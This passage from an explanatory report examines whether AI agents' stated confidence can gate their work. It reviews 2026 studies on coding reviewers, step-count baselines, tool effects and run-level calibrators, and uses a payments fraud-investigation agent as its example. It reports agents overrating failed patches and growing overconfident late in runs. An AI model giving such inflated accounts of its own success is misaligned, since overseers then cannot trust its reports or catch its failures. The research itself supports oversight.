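Stated confidence can also come from a second agent that looks at the task or the finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent must change several files in a large codebase and pass hidden tests. The second agent used the same model as the one doing the work. It could read files but couldn't run code.

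The model gave a probability of success before the work began, and again after seeing the finished patch. In a third version, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
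| Average after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate for finished patches, but only 35% worked. Gemini's estimates were mostly near 100% for both good and bad patches, and only about 20% of the patches with such high estimates passed. Accepting patches rated 95% or higher would have let most of Gemini's failures through.

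Seeing the finished patch didn't help the reviewers tell good work from bad. For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, although the intervals overlap widely (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the forecast was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

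If the same thing happens with fraud, an agent that reads a well-organized case against a supplier may become more confident because the report is coherent. But a forecast made before the investigation can't replace the review because, like P(IK), it isn't a probability of fraud.

The bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for good patches as well as bad ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Recalibrating the ordinary reviews gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant. Each bug-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

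Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% when 25% of a run's steps were done to 17% when 75% were done, and the 17% was below the true success rate. But the estimate dropped about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a falling estimate would be a poor reason to stop an investigation.

These reviewers could not run the tests, which is how programmers usually find out whether a patch works. A reviewer of a fraud report could check the bank records or delivery notes again, and might do better. The models are also about a year old. Still, the result is a reason not to trust the confidence number an agent gives after reading its own finished report.

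### Stated confidence against a step counter

In long runs, the number of steps taken so far is an alternative to any confidence signal and takes almost no computation. Lin and colleagues had agents state their chance of eventual success at every step, and compared these estimates with a simple model that used only the step number. They used ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several encyclopedia articles. The last two columns show the average stated chance minus the actual success rate, for early and late steps.

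| Agent and task | Average steps | AUROC, stated chance | AUROC, step count | Gap, early | Gap, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 3.2 | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 38.3 | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Stated confidence did clearly worse than the step count on the long tasks and about as well on the short ones. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence did significantly better than the step count on the same HotpotQA questions. That model's runs were so short and uniform that the step count was useless (0.495).

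The comparison somewhat favors the step counter. Every step counts as a separate reading, so a reading from step 45 of a failing run is compared with one from step 5 of a successful run. If the company checks all its agents at step 20, they all have the same step count, so the count can't distinguish between them. ALFWorld runs also end as soon as the agent succeeds, so a run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail. Length isn't the same signal in a fraud investigation, which may take many steps just because the file is large.

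The overconfidence at late steps appeared in all four experiments. In the Llama runs still going after step 40, the agent's stated chance of success averaged 83 percentage points above the actual success rate. An average over the whole run can hide this late overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident early in the run and overconfident late in it, and its calibration error across all steps was 0.125. Recalibrating all the readings together reduced that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A company should therefore calibrate on readings from the point in the run where it will apply the threshold.

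Lin and colleagues also used the planning program to find the first wrong step in each ALFWorld run that had one. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and at that step the models stated an average confidence of about 85% in the action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, yet only 8% to 10% of the runs succeeded. They attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the damage. Part of the link between early errors and failure may come from hard tasks, which would produce both.

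### Search results and calculations

The type of tool also seems to affect confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, which may return noisy or irrelevant material, from verification tools, such as a code interpreter, which run a calculation and return a definite result. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training the model to use the tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

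| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. The model got the same questions wrong throughout, so the change can't come from a tool correcting only the least confident mistakes.

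The experiment can't show that the tool type caused the difference, because search was always used for factual questions and code was always used for math. The finding also comes from one small model, and even the lowest value in the table, for answers that were all wrong, is 0.859.

An agent that investigates payments relies mostly on evidence tools. It can use code to confirm that six invoices add up to one purchase order, but it can't calculate why the supplier split the order. If the pattern holds for stronger models, each email or contract the agent retrieves could raise its confidence, even when the document has little to do with the case.

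Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward for calibration. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

1 + β_1 × (1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and −β_2 × q² for a wrong one.

A right answer therefore always scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent can't score higher by giving a wrong answer and admitting that it is unsure. When β_1 and β_2 are equal, the agent also scores highest when it states its true chance of being right. The training reduced calibration error by up to 68% across three small models, and the improvement carried over from a fixed collection of articles to live web search.

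### Calibrators trained on whole runs

A company could train a separate program to predict success from a record of the run, rather than rely on a single number. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC computes 48 features from the token probabilities of every step, including the values at the first and last steps, how much confidence varies within a step, how it changes between steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of success. The table compares a version that keeps only the most useful features with the agent's stated confidence.

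| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The calibration gains are larger than the ranking gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031 while the AUROC barely changed, so the program mostly learned to give low probabilities on a test where agents usually fail. On the factual questions, applying a fitted temperature to the last step's token probabilities gave almost the same calibration error as HTC (0.071) but worse ranking.

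Calibration also didn't always carry over to a new task. A program trained on MMLU-Pro's exam questions had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, as good as one trained on that exam, but its calibration error was 0.504. Training on seven sets of questions worked better. On GAIA, a separate set of tasks that require planning and tools, the program trained on all seven had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself, though its AUROC was lower (0.647 compared with 0.686). Even a calibration error of 0.118 is more than twice the 5% error rate that a 95% rule is supposed to allow.

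HTC treats a run as a sequence, but a mistake at step 3 may matter only at step 20, when the agent uses it. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, for example through repeated actions or error messages, and passes uncertainty along those links. In the failed runs they examined, the riskiest step could fall anywhere and wasn't usually near the end. For the open model MiniMax-M2.7, their method reached an average AUROC of 0.718 over three sets of agent tasks, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier method. The gain is modest, and the method also requires token probabilities.

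A company that uses GPT-6 Astra can't use either method because the model returns no token probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, estimates success from the model's internal activations, which only someone who runs the model can access.

The alternative is to train the agent to state better numbers during its run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has an agent state its chance of eventual success at every step and rewards it with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs raised its AUROC from near chance to 0.681 on ALFWorld, 0.722 on text adventures and 0.850 on simulated shopping. A program that used only the step number and the length of the output did better on the first two tasks, with 0.787 and 0.855, but worse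 on shopping, with 0.799. After Hathidara removed the part of the agent's confidence that step number and length could explain, the AUROCs were still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so training had added some information beyond those two measures.

Further tests, with an agent that learned while acting in ALFWorld, showed that this information was mostly about how difficult the task was. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task. For the payments agent, such a number would identify difficult files but would be much less likely to show that this investigation had gone wrong because of a misspelled name.

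### The effect of a long context alone

A long run also fills the model's context, the text it takes into account, with old tool results and abandoned ideas. This could distort confidence even if every step was correct. No published test seems to have measured how the four signals change when an agent's context gets longer but the relevant evidence stays the same.

The nearest experiment is in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which asked the model how confident it was in partial solutions, with and without additional context. On average, the model stated higher confidence in the same solution when the additional context was present. This suggests that a threshold fitted on short, clean files may be too lenient at the end of a long run.

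Length also matters for text the model wrote itself. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tracked calibration through long answers whose parts have known solutions. The calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end. But length isn't the only possible cause, because later parts may depend on earlier mistakes. *GreekMMLU* (2026) found almost no correlation between a question's length and the model's confidence, but exam questions are far shorter than an agent's records.

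In Sánchez's test, irrelevant documents made Fable 5's confident answers less accurate. This is consistent with the same worry, but the documents also made the right evidence harder to find, which could explain the drop in accuracy.

The company could separate these effects by taking payment files with known outcomes and adding unrelated invoices and old search results until the context reached 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The relevant evidence and the final question would stay the same, but the evidence would appear early in some contexts and late in others. If the stated probability of fraud rises with the padding but the share of actual frauds doesn't, the company should copy the relevant evidence into a fresh prompt before asking for the number.

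### When a run can't be repeated

Measuring agreement requires repeated runs, but some runs can't be repeated under the same conditions. If the agent emails the supplier to ask about the six invoices, the supplier will already know about the question when a second run sends the same email. Lin and colleagues also note that after an agent sends a message or deletes a file, the next run would start in a changed environment.

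The company can avoid part of this problem by having the agent investigate a copy of the records and disabling every tool that makes changes, so that the runs can start from the same state. But a copy can't provide a supplier's reply to a new email, and simulating the supplier would add randomness. In the τ²-bench tests, the simulated customer took part in every rerun, so Bouchard and Chauhan measured how consistent the agent and the customer were together.

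Keeping the record of one investigation and repeating only the final judgement takes less compute than repeating the whole investigation, but all the repeats then share the record's mistakes. Suppose a tool error has corrupted 10% of the records and leads to a wrong verdict each time, while verdicts based on the other 90% are right 98% of the time. Twenty repeats might agree on every payment, but only 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 88% of the verdicts would be right. Repeating the whole investigation could expose the error, because an agent that misspelled the supplier's name the first time might spell it correctly the next.

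Bouchard and Chauhan tried something close to this with gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks. They kept the transcript fixed and resampled only the agent's next action, which gave an AUROC of 0.588 at best. Full reruns gave 0.647 for the same model. This is weak evidence that full reruns are better, because the model succeeded on only 12 of the 50 tasks and the interval for full reruns is 0.461 to 0.810.

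Full reruns cost as much as the original investigation, so even three quadruple the bill. They also come too late if the agent has already acted. All the signals in that comparison describe finished runs, and nobody used them to stop an agent partway. For the payments agent, the check has to come before the first action the company can't undo, which may be an email to the supplier well before the escalation.
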